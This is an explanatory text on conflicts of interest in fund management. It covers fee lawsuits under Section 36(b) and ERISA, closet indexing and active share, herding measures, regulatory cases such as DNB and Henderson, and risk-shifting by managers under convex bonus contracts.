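Comparing a fund's fee with those of other funds may not reveal that it is too high. Most funds never seek competing bids for their management contract, because the company that founded the fund almost always runs it. If weak bargaining inflates fees across the industry, each fund's fee will look normal beside the others.

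Investors in the Oakmark funds tried a different comparison in *Jones v. Harris Associates*. Harris charged the Oakmark Fund 1% on its first $2 billion and less on the rest, down to 0.75%. Independent institutions with similar investment goals paid Harris only 0.35% on amounts above $500 million. In 2008, Judge Frank Easterbrook of the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled against the investors and rejected the Gartenberg test. He argued that a fiduciary must be honest but may charge what the market will bear. He reasoned that thousands of funds compete, that savers can leave any of them cheaply, and that sophisticated investors who compare prices protect those who do not.

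Judge Richard Posner dissented when the full court declined to rehear the case. He doubted that competition could control fees when directors throughout the industry have the same weak incentive to challenge them. He cited Camelia Kuhnen's finding that fund directors and management companies tend to hire each other based on past connections. He also thought the gap between Harris's two sets of prices deserved more attention.

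The evidence on withdrawals favours Posner. Among exchange-traded funds that follow share indices, the simple average fee is about three times the average weighted by assets. Some of those funds track unusual indices that cost more to follow, but the gap suggests that careful shoppers find the cheap funds but don't protect other investors by forcing expensive funds to cut their fees or close. Gil-Bazo and Ruiz-Verdú's finding that worse active funds charge more also supports Posner.

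Harris's fee could be lawful even if Posner was right about the market. A mutual fund needs services that a pension plan does not, such as daily pricing and help for thousands of small account holders. After paying for these services, Harris may have earned no more from Oakmark than from its other clients. In 2010 the Supreme Court unanimously restored the Gartenberg test and left the argument about competition to Congress. It held that judges may compare a fund's fee with what institutions pay if the services are similar enough, but should defer heavily to a well-informed board that followed a careful process. Harris won again when the case returned to the lower courts.

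After *Jones*, other investors also took AXA, Hartford, BlackRock and Metropolitan West to trial over their fees, and lost every case. The fees may have been fair, but the companies could also have won because the legal test allows a high fee as long as a diligent board approved it. Some companies settled or cut fees before trial, so Section 36(b) may have had more effect than the verdicts suggest.

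### Suing the employer

Workers have had more success suing the employers who choose their funds. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) requires those who run a workplace retirement plan to act with the care, skill and diligence of a prudent person familiar with such matters. They must repay any losses caused by a breach. An employer with thousands of workers can negotiate much lower fees than a single saver, so a worker can argue that the employer failed to use its bargaining power.

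In *Tibble v. Edison International*, workers complained that their plan had bought retail shares of mutual funds although it qualified for institutional shares. Both gave the buyer the same portfolio, but the retail shares cost more. They were therefore a dominated product, one that leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every possible outcome, so the mistake could be identified without a forecast or benchmark. The employer argued that ERISA's six-year time limit barred claims over some of the funds because it had chosen them more than six years before the suit. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that plan fiduciaries have a continuing duty to monitor investments and remove imprudent ones, so the age of the original choice does not by itself bar a claim.

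Workers sued Northwestern University, complaining that some of the more than 400 investments in its retirement plans were needlessly expensive. A lower court dismissed the suit because the plans also offered cheap funds. In *Hughes v. Northwestern University* (2022), the Supreme Court held that offering good options does not excuse offering bad ones. The lower court had assumed that workers would find the cheap funds themselves, which is doubtful because Wharton students could not reliably do so when choosing among only four funds.

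ERISA bans certain dealings between a plan and firms connected with it, including the company that keeps the plan's records, but exempts necessary services at a reasonable price. In *Cunningham v. Cornell University* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously decided that workers need only allege such a dealing, and that the employer must then prove that the exemption applies. Under section 36(b), by contrast, the investor has to show that the price is excessive.

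Employers feared that workers could now sue over almost any routine contract. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Cornell decision sets low pleading bar for ERISA claims* lists ways judges can stop weak cases early, including limits on gathering evidence and penalties for lawyers who bring baseless claims. Justice Samuel Alito suggested that judges could also make workers answer the employer's defence in writing before the case goes further.

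### Poor returns as grounds for a suit

In *Anderson v. Intel*, the Supreme Court has to decide what workers must allege when they sue over poor returns. After the 2008 financial crisis, Intel's retirement plans put a large part of their custom-built funds into hedge funds, private equity and commodities. By the end of 2013, these made up as much as 37% of one fund, according to *ERISA Meaningful Benchmark Rule* (Poindexter, 2026), a blog article published by a company that sells insurance to plan fiduciaries. The funds did better than their rivals in bad years but fell behind in the long bull market that followed. Workers sued over the poor returns and fees (Baker Botts, *U.S. Supreme Court Poised to Address ERISA Pleading Standards for Underperformance Claims*, 2026).

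A district court dismissed the suit, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2025. The workers had compared Intel's funds with ordinary retirement funds that held more shares, but the appeals court required a "meaningful benchmark", an investment with similar aims and risks. Poindexter counts four other federal appeals courts that require one, while another treats comparisons as one factor among several.

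Employers say a looser standard would let workers sue whenever a different strategy happened to do better. ERIC, a group that represents large employers, likens the workers' comparison to timing a marathon runner against a sprinter. PLANSPONSOR's *DOL Backs Intel in 'Meaningful Benchmark' Supreme Court Case* reports that the US Department of Labor also supports Intel. The trial lawyers' association AAJ (2026), which supports the workers, argues in a brief that ERISA's text does not require a meaningful benchmark and that Congress meant lawsuits to protect retirement savings.

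The statistics of returns support Intel, because a decade of results is weak evidence of a manager's skill even against a suitable benchmark, and against an unsuitable one it mostly shows which kind of asset did well. But the workers have a good argument that a strict rule could leave the choice of strategy beyond challenge. If their complaint is that ordinary workers' savings should not be in hedge funds at all, comparing Intel's funds with others full of hedge funds would not test it. Intel has the documents that would show how carefully it chose the strategy, and workers usually see them only if their suit survives a motion to dismiss.

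The Court heard the case on 6 October 2026. The justices appeared likely to side with Intel, according to Law360's *Justices Seem To Support End To Intel 401(k) Fund Suit*, but they had not ruled by early December. A ruling for Intel would probably harm suits like *Tibble* less, because a cheaper version of the same fund is about as meaningful a benchmark as workers could find.

### Whether the suits have lowered fees

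Fees in workplace plans fell as the lawsuits multiplied. Investors in equity mutual funds in 401(k) plans, the main type of US workplace savings plan, paid an asset-weighted average of 0.77% a year in 2000 and 0.31% in 2023, according to ICI. George Mellman and Geoffrey Sanzenbacher of Boston College noted in 2018 that plans had also moved towards index funds, as we would expect if employers feared being sued over costs.

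That is a fall of 60%, but the average for all US equity mutual funds fell by 58% over the same period, from 0.99% to 0.42%. Since most fund money outside workplace plans has no comparable legal protection, something other than lawsuits must explain much of the decline. The comparison could miss part of the suits' effect, because the wider average includes plan money and many suits target record-keeping charges, which fund expense ratios may not include. New disclosure rules in 2012 also made plan fees easier to see. A better test would compare fees at similar plans before and after some of their employers were sued, or across regions where courts made such suits easier or harder to bring.

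Critics say these lawsuits mainly benefit lawyers. In 2026, the payroll company ADP agreed to pay $48 million to settle claims about underperforming funds, according to Law360's *ADP Will Pay $48M To 401(k) Plan Participants In ERISA Suit*. Lawyers in such cases commonly ask for up to a third, which here would be $16 million. Smaller settlements leave little for each worker. The Nemours Foundation, for example, settled a suit over excessive fees for $2.3 million, according to Law360's *$2.3M Nemours Foundation's ERISA Deal Clears 1st Hurdle*.

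But settlement payments are a poor measure of what workers gain. If the threat of a suit makes a $2 billion plan switch to share classes that cost 0.1 percentage points less, its members save $2 million a year, with no share going to lawyers. The threat also has drawbacks. The American Benefits Council, an employers' group, warns in PLANSPONSOR's *American Benefits Council Urges Supreme Court to Reject ERISA Claims* that suits based on hindsight harm the savers they are supposed to protect. Employers may offer less generous plans to cover the cost of insurance and legal defence, or avoid an unusual investment that would have suited their workers. But if caution leads them to favour cheap index funds, it probably does workers little harm, because most active funds perform poorly.

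The suits have probably lowered costs most where the waste was easiest to prove, as with needlessly expensive share classes. They depend on workers being able to sue as a group, since few individual losses would cover a lawyer's bill. Law360's *5 Big ERISA Litigation Developments From 2026's First Half* (2026) reports that one federal appeals court overturned the certification of a class of participants in Genworth Financial's plan. A worker who changes jobs and moves the plan savings into an individual retirement account generally loses the employer's bargaining power and the right to sue the employer over the account's funds.

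## Closet indexing and herding

A fund that charges 1% a year for active management may hold mostly the same shares, in the same proportions, as an index fund that charges 0.05%. Critics call this closet indexing. Managers may also buy and sell the same shares as each other at the same time, which economists call herding. Both practices can protect a manager's job at the client's expense, but both can also have innocent explanations.

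### Measuring how active a fund is

The usual measure is active share, which Cremers and Petajisto (2009), in *How Active Is Your Fund Manager?*, introduced. It is the share of a portfolio, by weight, that differs from its benchmark:

active share = ½ × sum of |fund weight − benchmark weight|

The sum covers every company in either the fund or the benchmark. Take a benchmark of three companies and a fund that holds the same three:

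| Company | Benchmark | Fund | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| C | 20% | 60% | 40 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, and the active share is half of that, or 40%. Halving avoids counting each decision twice, since the manager can buy extra shares in C only with money kept out of A and B.

Only the part that differs can beat the benchmark, so Cremers and Curtis (2016), in *Do Mutual Fund Investors Get What They Pay For?*, charge the whole cost of active management to that part. Suppose the fund above charges 1.00% and an index fund charges 0.05%. The nurse with $125,000 would pay the active fund $1,250 a year. She could hold the overlapping $75,000 in the index fund for $37.50, which leaves $1,212.50 as the price of managing the other $50,000. That is about 2.4%:

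(1.00% − 60% × 0.05%) / 40% = 2.4%

The active part has to beat the benchmark by almost as much every year before she does better than in the index fund.

Active share does not measure whether the chosen shares move together. *Active Share and Mutual Fund Performance* (Petajisto, 2013) describes a hypothetical index of 50 industries with 20 companies in each. A manager who buys one company per industry, and keeps each industry at its index weight, has an active share of about 95%. Many of these bets cancel out, so tracking error is low. Another manager might hold most of the index and put a little extra into technology shares. Active share is then low, but tracking error is high because technology shares rise and fall together. Researchers therefore use both measures, and a closet indexer scores low on each.

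| Fund in 2009 | Active share | Tracking error | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMI Large Cap | 95% | 5.4% | 24 companies across many industries |
| GMO Quality | 65% | 12.9% | Bets on whole sectors and types of share |
| RiverSource Disciplined Equity | 44% | 3.1% | 276 companies, more than half of the index |

Most researchers call a fund a closet indexer if its active share, the percentage of its portfolio that differs from the index, is below 60%. About half of an index, by value, does worse than the index, so a manager whose portfolio overlaps the index by more than half must own some shares for a reason other than expecting them to beat it. This supports a cutoff of 50%, and Cremers and Curtis concede that the extra ten points are a matter of judgement.

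### What closet indexers earn for their clients

Petajisto sorted US equity funds by active share and tracking error and followed their returns from 1990 to 2009. Closet indexers' holdings beat their benchmarks by 0.44% a year before costs, which could have been luck, but their investors trailed by 0.91% a year after costs. For a fund with the group's average tracking error of 3.5%, a client would need about 60 years of returns to establish a shortfall of that size, whereas a single list of holdings shows the fund's overlap with the index.

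Other samples give similar results for the least active funds. LeCompte's *Measuring the Level and Persistence of Active Fund Management* reports the figures from a 2007 draft of Cremers and Petajisto's paper. Cremers's *Active Share and the Three Pillars of Active Management* (2016) extended the data to 2015 and adjusted for the types of shares that funds held.

| Source | Sample | Least active funds, net | Most active funds, net |
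|---|---|---|---|
| Cremers and Petajisto | 2,647 US funds, 1980–2003 | −1.4% a year | +1.1% a year |
| Petajisto | US funds, 1990–2009 | −0.91% | +1.26% |
| Cremers | About 3,100 US funds, 1990–2015 | −1.37% | +0.71%, within the range of luck |

Cremers and Curtis find that 12% of the money in active US equity funds was in closet indexers at the end of 2014, nearly all of it in funds that buy large companies. Those closet indexers had a lower average expense ratio than all active large-company funds (0.84% against 1.05%), but charged more for the actively managed part of their portfolios (1.54% against 1.36%). Funds that combined the lowest active share with the highest fees trailed their benchmarks by 1.84% a year.

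Petajisto estimates that closet indexers held a much larger share of US fund assets, about a third at the end of 2009. Part of the gap reflects a real decline, but the estimate also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. The Growth Fund of America, then the largest US equity fund with $140 billion, had an active share of 54%. Its ten managers each ran a separate portfolio, so each may have been quite active while their bets cancelled out across the whole fund.

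Closet indexing is more common outside the United States. *Indexing and Active Fund Management*, by Cremers, Ferreira and colleagues, studied funds from 32 countries between 2002 and 2010. In 2010, closet indexers held 20% of all equity fund assets. Their share was 15% in the United States, 32% in the United Kingdom and 56% in Sweden. They cost investors 1.64% a year, compared with 1.66% for truly active funds. The truly active funds beat their benchmarks by 1.04% a year after fees when weighted by assets, but by only 0.12% when weighted equally, so large funds account for much of that success.

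Cremers and colleagues also tested whether competition from index funds makes managers more active. Several countries passed pension laws that made index funds easier to buy, for reasons largely unrelated to the local fund industry. After such a law, active funds in that country raised their active share by one or two percentage points and cut their yearly cost by about 0.05 percentage points, compared with funds elsewhere. This small effect suggests that some closet indexing survives because clients have few cheap alternatives.

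### The dispute over active share

Fund companies began to advertise high active share as a sign of skill, and three researchers at AQR objected. *Deactivating Active Share* (Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski, 2016) used the same data and found that active share mostly reflects the kind of company a fund buys. Funds that buy small companies nearly always have a high active share because their indices contain so many stocks. *A Reality Check on Active Share*, by the same researchers in Institutional Investor, reports that even the most active quarter of large-company funds had lower active shares than the least active quarter of small-company funds. The headline results therefore compare small-company funds with large-company funds, and the small-company funds happened to do better against their benchmarks in those years.

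When Frazzini and colleagues compared funds only with others that had the same benchmark, the more active funds did better for about half of the benchmarks and worse for the rest. Among the roughly 356 funds measured against the S&P 500, the more active ones did better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Cremers replies that dividing the funds into 17 groups leaves many groups with too few funds to detect a difference. When he combines all large-company funds, the more active ones do significantly better. He also points out that low-active-share funds trailed in AQR's own tests, by 0.71% or 0.88% a year depending on the method, and that neither figure is likely to be due to luck.

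Both sides have a commercial interest. Cremers consults for firms that sell high-active-share funds, and Cremers and Curtis had used an AQR fund with an active share of 49% as a case study. But Cremers's own data support AQR on the most active funds. Most of those funds' gains came in 2000 and 2001, when technology shares crashed, and they have mostly lagged since. Christopher Jones and Haitao Mo tested many published predictors of fund performance, including active share, in *Out-of-Sample Performance of Mutual Fund Predictors* (2021). On average, the predictors lost at least half their power after the period in which researchers discovered them.

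A high active share is weak evidence of skill, and an investor who picks funds by it will probably be disappointed. The case against expensive funds with a low active share is much stronger because it does not depend on a theory of skill. A portfolio that is mostly the index will earn roughly the index return, minus the manager's fees.

### Managers with more money than ideas

In Berk and Green's model, a skilled manager with surplus money puts it in the index, at no cost to clients. Cremers and Curtis accept that a fund's size can lead to indexing of this kind. In Petajisto's data, closet indexers had average assets of $2.0 billion, compared with $430 million for the most active stock pickers.

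The history of Fidelity Magellan, once the largest US mutual fund, is hard to reconcile with this defence. Under Jeffrey Vinik, its assets grew from $20 billion to $55 billion while its active share rose from 62% to 76%. Robert Stansky took over in 1996 and cut active share to 40% within two years, then to about a third. For nearly ten years the fund trailed the S&P 500 by about 1% a year, roughly its fee. At the end of 2001 Magellan held $103.6 billion and was collecting about $780 million a year. When Harry Lange replaced Stansky in October 2005, active share jumped from below 40% to 66% in three months. A fund with no room for active positions could not have changed so quickly. Lange lost heavily in 2008, but investors again had a portfolio they could not get from an index fund.

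Closet indexers' returns do not fit the defence either, since their clients trail the index by about the fee. A manager who cared only about the existing clients could have closed the fund to new money or cut the fee as it grew. Most closet indexers are also not waiting for better opportunities, because active share hardly changes from year to year in most funds. Still, Cremers and colleagues admit that they cannot tell from holdings whether a manager never looked for good investments or looked and found none.

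### Why staying close to the benchmark protects a career

Suppose a manager thinks a company that makes up 6% of the index is overpriced. If she leaves it out and the price rises by half, her fund falls about 3 points behind the benchmark and she has to explain why. If she holds it at its index weight and the price halves, her clients lose about 3 points, but the benchmark falls by as much, so hardly anyone will ask why. Bonuses tied to the benchmark add to the pressure to hold the stock.

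David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that a sensible employer can reward imitation. In their model, able managers receive useful information about an investment and weak managers receive noise. Nobody, including the managers, knows who is able. Able managers tend to agree because they see the same evidence, so when it is misleading, they are wrong together. An employer who sees two managers make opposite choices will therefore suspect that at least one of them is weak. If both make the same choice and the investment fails, the employer may instead blame a surprise that would have caught able managers too. A manager whose research contradicts a colleague's earlier decision therefore does better to follow the colleague, and the client loses the benefit of that research.

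In a 1999 study of US fund managers in the early 1990s, Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found that fund companies were quicker to dismiss young managers than older ones after poor returns. Young managers also took less risk on individual companies and held portfolios closer to those of their peers. This fits the explanation that managers herd to protect their careers, since an older manager with a long record has less to fear from one bad year. But fund companies do not assign managers at random, and they may give their more conventional funds to beginners.

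Petajisto finds that funds' average active share falls after market declines and when stock prices diverge more than usual. Managers' fear of dismissal could explain both patterns, but so could a limit on tracking error. When individual stocks swing more widely, the same active share produces a larger tracking error, so a manager who must keep it below 4% has to move closer to the index. In that case, the way the client or employer chose to evaluate the manager causes at least some of the closet indexing.

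The harm from closet indexing also depends on the manager's skill. A client gains nothing from bold bets by a manager who cannot tell good shares from bad, and might be better off if that manager copied the index, in which case the harm comes from paying a fee for active management.

### Measuring herding

Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny devised the standard measure of herding in 1992. For each share in each quarter, they counted how many managers had bought it and how many had sold it:

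H = |B / (B + S) − p| − AF

B is the number of managers buying the stock, S is the number selling it, and p is the proportion of all managers' trades that quarter that were purchases. Subtracting p removes the effect of new deposits, which make managers buy more of everything. AF is the average gap between the proportion of buyers and p that would occur if managers traded independently. Suppose ten managers trade a stock, eight of them buy, and p is 50%. The gap between 80% and 50% is 30 points. Ten coin tosses miss an even split by 12.3 points on average, so H is 30 minus 12.3, or 17.7 points.

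Real markets show much less herding. Lakonishok and colleagues studied 769 US pension funds from 1985 to 1989 and found an average herding measure of 2.7%. If half of all trades were purchases, about 53 of every 100 managers trading a typical share were on the same side. Russ Wermers found 3.4% for US mutual funds from 1975 to 1994, with more herding in small companies' shares and among growth funds. The measure counts only trades, so it misses managers who all hold the same index portfolio without trading.

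Managers can also trade alike without copying each other. When a company warns of lower profits, many will sell for the same good reason. To distinguish this from copying, researchers look at later prices. If the managers traded on good information, the price should hold or keep moving in the direction of their trades, but if they merely followed one another, it should eventually reverse. Wermers found that shares funds had bought together outperformed those they had sold together by 4 percentage points over the next six months, which suggests that the funds were trading on good information.

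Amil Dasgupta, Andrea Prat and Michela Verardo reported in 2011 that shares institutions had bought for several quarters in a row later did worse than those they had kept selling. Institutions probably respond to real news at first, then keep trading in the same direction for too long.

In a more direct test in 2014, Nerissa Brown, Kelsey Wei and Wermers compared how managers responded to the same changes in stockbrokers' recommendations. Managers with more reason to worry about their careers followed the recommendations more closely, and from the mid-1990s the price changes that accompanied their trades later reversed. Shared information alone doesn't easily explain this, since everyone could read the recommendations and prices overshot.

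Hao Jiang and Verardo found in 2018 that funds that follow the crowd earn over 2 percentage points a year less than funds that trade against it. They attribute the gap to skill, because the managers who traded against the crowd also chose better among shares it had ignored. If this explanation is right, making the other funds trade independently would do little for their clients.

### What regulators and courts have done

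The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, screened 2,600 equity funds for 2012 to 2014. About 15% had an active share below 60% and a tracking error below 4%, and about 7% met stricter limits of 50% and 3%, according to International Adviser. ESMA also read the funds' investor documents, which tended to confirm the suspicion of closet indexing, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA updates on supervisory work on closet indexing*. The European fund industry's association objected that some truly active funds score low on both measures (William Fry's *EFAMA Issues Report on Closet Index Funds* (2016)).

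ESMA left individual cases to national regulators, who did not always agree with the statistics. Luxembourg's regulator also reviewed how managers worked and what they told investors. In 2017 it reported no closet indexers except one case still under scrutiny, according to Mondaq. Cremers and colleagues had classified 26% of Luxembourg's equity fund assets as closet-indexed. Their cut-off probably includes some honest funds, but such a wide gap also suggests the regulator required much stronger proof.

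Norwegian investors won the clearest court victory. The Norwegian Consumer Council sued the asset management arm of DNB, the country's largest bank, on behalf of 180,000 people who had held three of its funds between 2010 and 2014. The Council put the overcharge at 1.5% a year, the difference between the fees of the fund DNB Norge and DNB's own index fund (Norwegian Consumer Council, 2016). DNB won in the Oslo city court in 2018 but lost on appeal, and the Supreme Court upheld the investors' right to a lower fee (*Non-compliant management of securities funds*, 2020). It held that they had received less active management than the funds' rules and documents led them to expect (University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2020).

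DNB had to repay about 350 million kroner, or roughly 1,900 kroner per investor. This was about half of the claim, so investors still paid more than they would have in the index fund. They won without having to show that the manager lacked skill or that a better fund would have earned more. Such cases may become rarer because the court has since limited who can finance a suit that automatically includes every customer (BAHR's *New ruling from the Supreme Court*).

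In 2019 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Henderson Global Investors about £1.9 million. Henderson had decided in 2011 to manage two funds less actively and told most of its institutional clients, but for almost five years it did not tell retail investors, who kept paying the old fees.

American investors have brought few cases over closet indexing. Cremers and Curtis argue that a closet indexer's prospectus could be misleading under securities law, and that the price investors pay for the active part of the portfolio could help prove an excessive fee under section 36(b). But prospectuses commit funds to very little. Magellan used almost the same description of its strategy in 2002 and 2007, although its active share had risen from about a third to above 60%.

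The New York attorney general's office therefore pressed for disclosure instead. In April 2018 it announced that thirteen large fund companies had agreed to publish their equity funds' active share, a figure that institutional clients could often already get.

Disclosing active share helps clients only if managers do not trade just to raise it. A manager can raise a fund's active share from 58% to 62% by swapping one bank's shares for another's without an opinion on either, a risk that *Active Share a Blessing and a Curse* also raises. Cremers and Curtis report that the proportion of US fund assets held by closet indexers fell after 2009, while the proportion in funds with an active share between 60% and 70% rose by almost as much. Some of those managers may have become more active. If others only wanted to pass the 60% cutoff, their funds should keep trailing the benchmark by about the fee.

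## Risk-taking under incentive pay

A closet indexer takes less risk than the client is paying for. Convex pay, which rises more after good results than it falls after bad ones, can instead encourage managers to take extra risk that raises their own expected income but not the client's.

Hedge fund managers' pay usually has this shape:

pay = m × assets + p × max(gain, 0)

Here m is the yearly fee, p is the manager's share of profits, and max(gain, 0) is the gain, or zero if the fund loses money. Suppose p is 20%, and the manager can choose between a sure gain of 5% and an even chance of gaining or losing 20%. The table leaves out the yearly fee because it is the same in both cases.

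| Choice | Fund's gain | Manager's share | Left for the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Gamble, if it succeeds | 20% | 4% | 16% |
| Gamble, if it fails | −20% | 0% | −20% |
| Gamble, on average | 0% | 2% | −2% |

The gamble earns the fund nothing on average but doubles the manager's expected share of profits. The client gives up a certain 4% return and instead loses 2% on average.

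The manager's profit share works like a call option, which is the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The holder profits if the price rises and can let the option lapse if it falls, so bigger price swings make it more valuable. If a fund's gains average zero and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ (the fund's volatility), the average of max(gain, 0) is about 0.4 × σ. On a $1 billion fund with a 20% profit share, the expected bonus is about $4 million when volatility is 5% and $8 million when it is 10%. The extra $4 million comes from the client, because the fund's average gain is still zero.

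Fund flows can create the same payoff shape without a bonus. Suppose a $1 billion fund charges 1% of assets, and an excellent year attracts $300 million, a terrible year drives away $50 million and an average year changes nothing. An even chance of an excellent or a terrible year then adds $125 million to expected assets and $1.25 million a year to expected fees. Sirri and Tufano found this shape in fund flows, although Spiegel and Zhang dispute that it exists.

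### Gambling to catch up

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, compared the fund industry to a tournament. If the year's best performers win most of the new money, a manager who is behind in June has little to lose by falling further and a lot to gain by catching up. They tested this on 334 US growth funds from 1976 to 1991, comparing each fund's volatility earlier and later in the year. Mid-year losers raised their volatility more than mid-year winners did. The difference grew over time, as the industry expanded and savers became more aware of performance.

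Chevalier and Ellison (1997), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, found that funds well ahead of their peers also had an incentive to take more risk, because a little more luck could put them on the published lists of top performers.

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test on losers with daily returns, and the tournament effect disappeared. The earlier test used monthly returns, which provide only about six observations for each half of the year. A volatility estimate from six returns is typically off by about a third, while the error with 125 daily returns is about 6%. Busse traced the earlier result to a bias in the monthly estimates, which arises because each day's return is correlated with the next day's.

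Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found a different flaw, which he called sorting bias. Suppose two funds normally have a volatility of 16%, but by chance one has 20% in the first half of a year and the other has 12%. If the market rises, the riskier fund will probably be ahead in June. When both funds then return to 16%, the leader's volatility falls by a fifth and the trailing fund's rises by a third, so the trailing manager seems to be gambling, although neither manager has reacted to the rankings. If the market falls, the riskier fund will probably be behind, and the same return to normal makes the trailing manager look cautious. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind raised their risk in the second half, whether the market had risen or fallen in the first.

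Total volatility may also be the wrong measure of risk-taking. A manager who trails the S&P 500 could move half the fund into cash. This roughly halves the fund's volatility but is still a large bet against the benchmark, because the fund will catch up if the market falls and drop further behind if it rises. Chen and Pennacchi (2009), in *Does Prior Performance Affect a Mutual Fund’s Choice of Risk?*, therefore argue that researchers should look at tracking error, and find that trailing funds raise it but not necessarily their total volatility. Similarly, in Basak, Pavlova and Shapiro's *Optimal Asset Allocation and Risk Shifting in Money Management*, a manager who gambles to finish ahead of the benchmark may raise or lower the portfolio's volatility, depending on her risk tolerance.

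A tournament may not make losers take more risk than winners. Basak and Makarov (2010), in *Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints*, model a large number of managers who want to stand out from the industry average and can hold only shares or a safe bond. The mid-year winners choose shares, because the same percentage swing has a larger effect on the full-year result of a fund that is already ahead, and the losers stand out by holding bonds. Busse wrote of his own data that "if anything, the results indicate the opposite" of the tournament hypothesis, but Basak and Makarov point out that such results fit their version of a tournament. A difference in risk between winners and losers, in either direction, is therefore weak evidence about what motivates managers unless researchers also know how they are paid.

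Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, suggest that the leading manager may cut risk to protect the lead, while the others keep taking as much as they can. In their model, managers compete for a single prize and face a maximum level of risk, which they all take at first. The leader cuts risk in the last period, but only if the lead is large, because with many rivals there is a good chance that one of them gets lucky.

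They tested the model on daily returns from 1999 to 2022. Funds in the top fifth at the end of June cut their yearly volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle, and those with the biggest leads cut it most. The cuts were also deeper when the researchers measured the lead later in the year. This would explain Brown and colleagues' finding even if losing funds took no extra risk, since they compared the two groups only with each other and could not tell which had changed its volatility. But trailing funds also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points, which the model does not predict. The two groups' cuts therefore differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, too little to matter much to a client.

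### What the manager's own contract rewards

Most tournament studies infer managers' motives from fund flows, but flows mainly benefit the management company, and the portfolio manager has a separate contract. Ma, Tang and Gómez found in 2016 that more than 79% of US fund managers had bonuses that depended on the fund's performance relative to a benchmark. These contracts reward managers who beat the benchmark without penalising those who fall short, and the bonus can reach three times the salary.

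Such a bonus is an option on the gap between the fund and its benchmark, and extra risk adds most to its value when that gap is close to zero. If volatility over the rest of the year is 5%, one more point of volatility adds about 0.4 points to the expected value of max(gap, 0) for a fund level with its benchmark, but only about 0.05 points for a fund 10 points ahead or behind. The effect is smaller for those funds because a manager who is far behind will probably miss the bonus even with the extra risk, and one who is far ahead will probably get it without it.

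Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan (2019) tested this prediction in *Do Portfolio Manager Contracts Contract Portfolio Management?*. An earlier draft, *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, describes the data, which cover 3,265 US equity funds from 2000 to 2013. Funds close to their benchmarks in June increased their tracking error most between the first and second halves of the year. The researchers also read what funds disclosed about managers' pay between 2005 and 2010. Funds that named a clear benchmark for the bonus shifted risk the most, while those without performance pay showed no such pattern. The pattern also vanished when the researchers assigned each fund a random benchmark, which makes a general drift in volatility an unlikely cause.

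Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan also matched funds with performance pay to similar funds without it, and the result held. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers observe, and a company might offer bonuses to managers who already like risk. Still, this is probably the best evidence that pay affects risk in mutual funds.

It may also account for the result that Chen, Hughson and Stoughton's model could not explain. The median fund in Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan's data was only 0.1% ahead of its benchmark at mid-year, so extra risk is often most valuable to funds in the middle of the rankings. If those funds raise their risk, both leaders and trailers will seem to cut theirs by comparison.

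Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan found that flows had no significant effect on risk-taking once they controlled for the distance from the benchmark. Flows still matter to managers because they change the assets a manager runs. In *Fund Flows and Income Risk of Fund Managers*, Cen, Dou and colleagues used US census records and found that pay depends mainly on those assets, although returns also affect bonuses directly. The bonus may therefore still determine whether a gamble in the second half of the year is worthwhile.

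Many fund companies hire outside firms to run some of their funds, under contracts with stronger incentives than their own managers have. Lee, Patel and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Risk of Outsourcing*, find that the convexity of these contracts makes outsourced funds' portfolio choices about twice as risky as those of funds run in-house, and that the outsourced funds perform worse as a result. Companies could limit the damage by hiring a firm located nearby or by putting the outside firm's name on the fund, which would also put its reputation at stake.

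### What clients lose

A manager may also take more risk after finding better opportunities, which would benefit clients. Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009), in *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, therefore examined how funds performed after their risk changed, using 2,335 US equity funds between 1980 and 2006. They calculated how volatile each fund's latest holdings would have been over the previous three years, then subtracted the fund's actual volatility. Because both figures cover the same months, a turbulent market alone cannot make it look as if a manager chose to take more risk.

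Funds that had raised their risk the most subsequently earned an alpha of −2.6% a year, compared with −0.7% for funds whose risk was stable. The underperformance came mostly from concentrated bets on particular companies or industries. Holding less cash or buying shares that amplify market movements did little harm, so failed attempts to time the market do not explain it. Trading costs are also an unlikely explanation, since the poor results were mostly in funds that traded little.

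Huang and colleagues attribute these results to either weak ability or an agency problem. A manager with poor judgement may take riskier positions while sincerely believing in them. To separate the explanations, they compared funds by fee level, since funds with higher fees gain more from attracting money. Among funds with above-median fees, 14.7% raised their volatility by more than 2.5 points, and these funds later earned an alpha of −2.9%. Among cheaper funds, only 10.5% raised it that much, and their alpha was −1.2%. This fits the agency explanation, but expensive funds perform worse anyway, so the difference in alpha is weaker evidence than the difference in how often funds raised their risk.

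In a draft paper, Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan use Huang and colleagues' method to estimate that risk-shifting linked to managers' contracts cost US investors about $26 billion a year. The figure is probably too high if some of the managers who shifted risk were bad at choosing shares, because those managers would have lost money under any contract.

*An Empirical study on Mutual fund factor-risk-shifting and its intensity* (2025) gives a more favourable picture. It reports that Indian equity funds whose mix of risks changed two or three times performed better, while four or five changes brought little or no benefit. This is only a correlation, and changing the mix of risks need not increase total risk. The result may show that some managers adapt well to new conditions, but the study does not test whether taking more risk to earn a bonus helps clients.

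### Why convex pay can make managers cautious

The option argument assumes that managers care only about their average pay. Most people also dislike large swings in income, especially when much of their wealth depends on one job. Suppose a manager is almost certain of a $2 million bonus and could gamble it for an even chance of $4 million or nothing. The average is the same, so a manager who dislikes risk will refuse.

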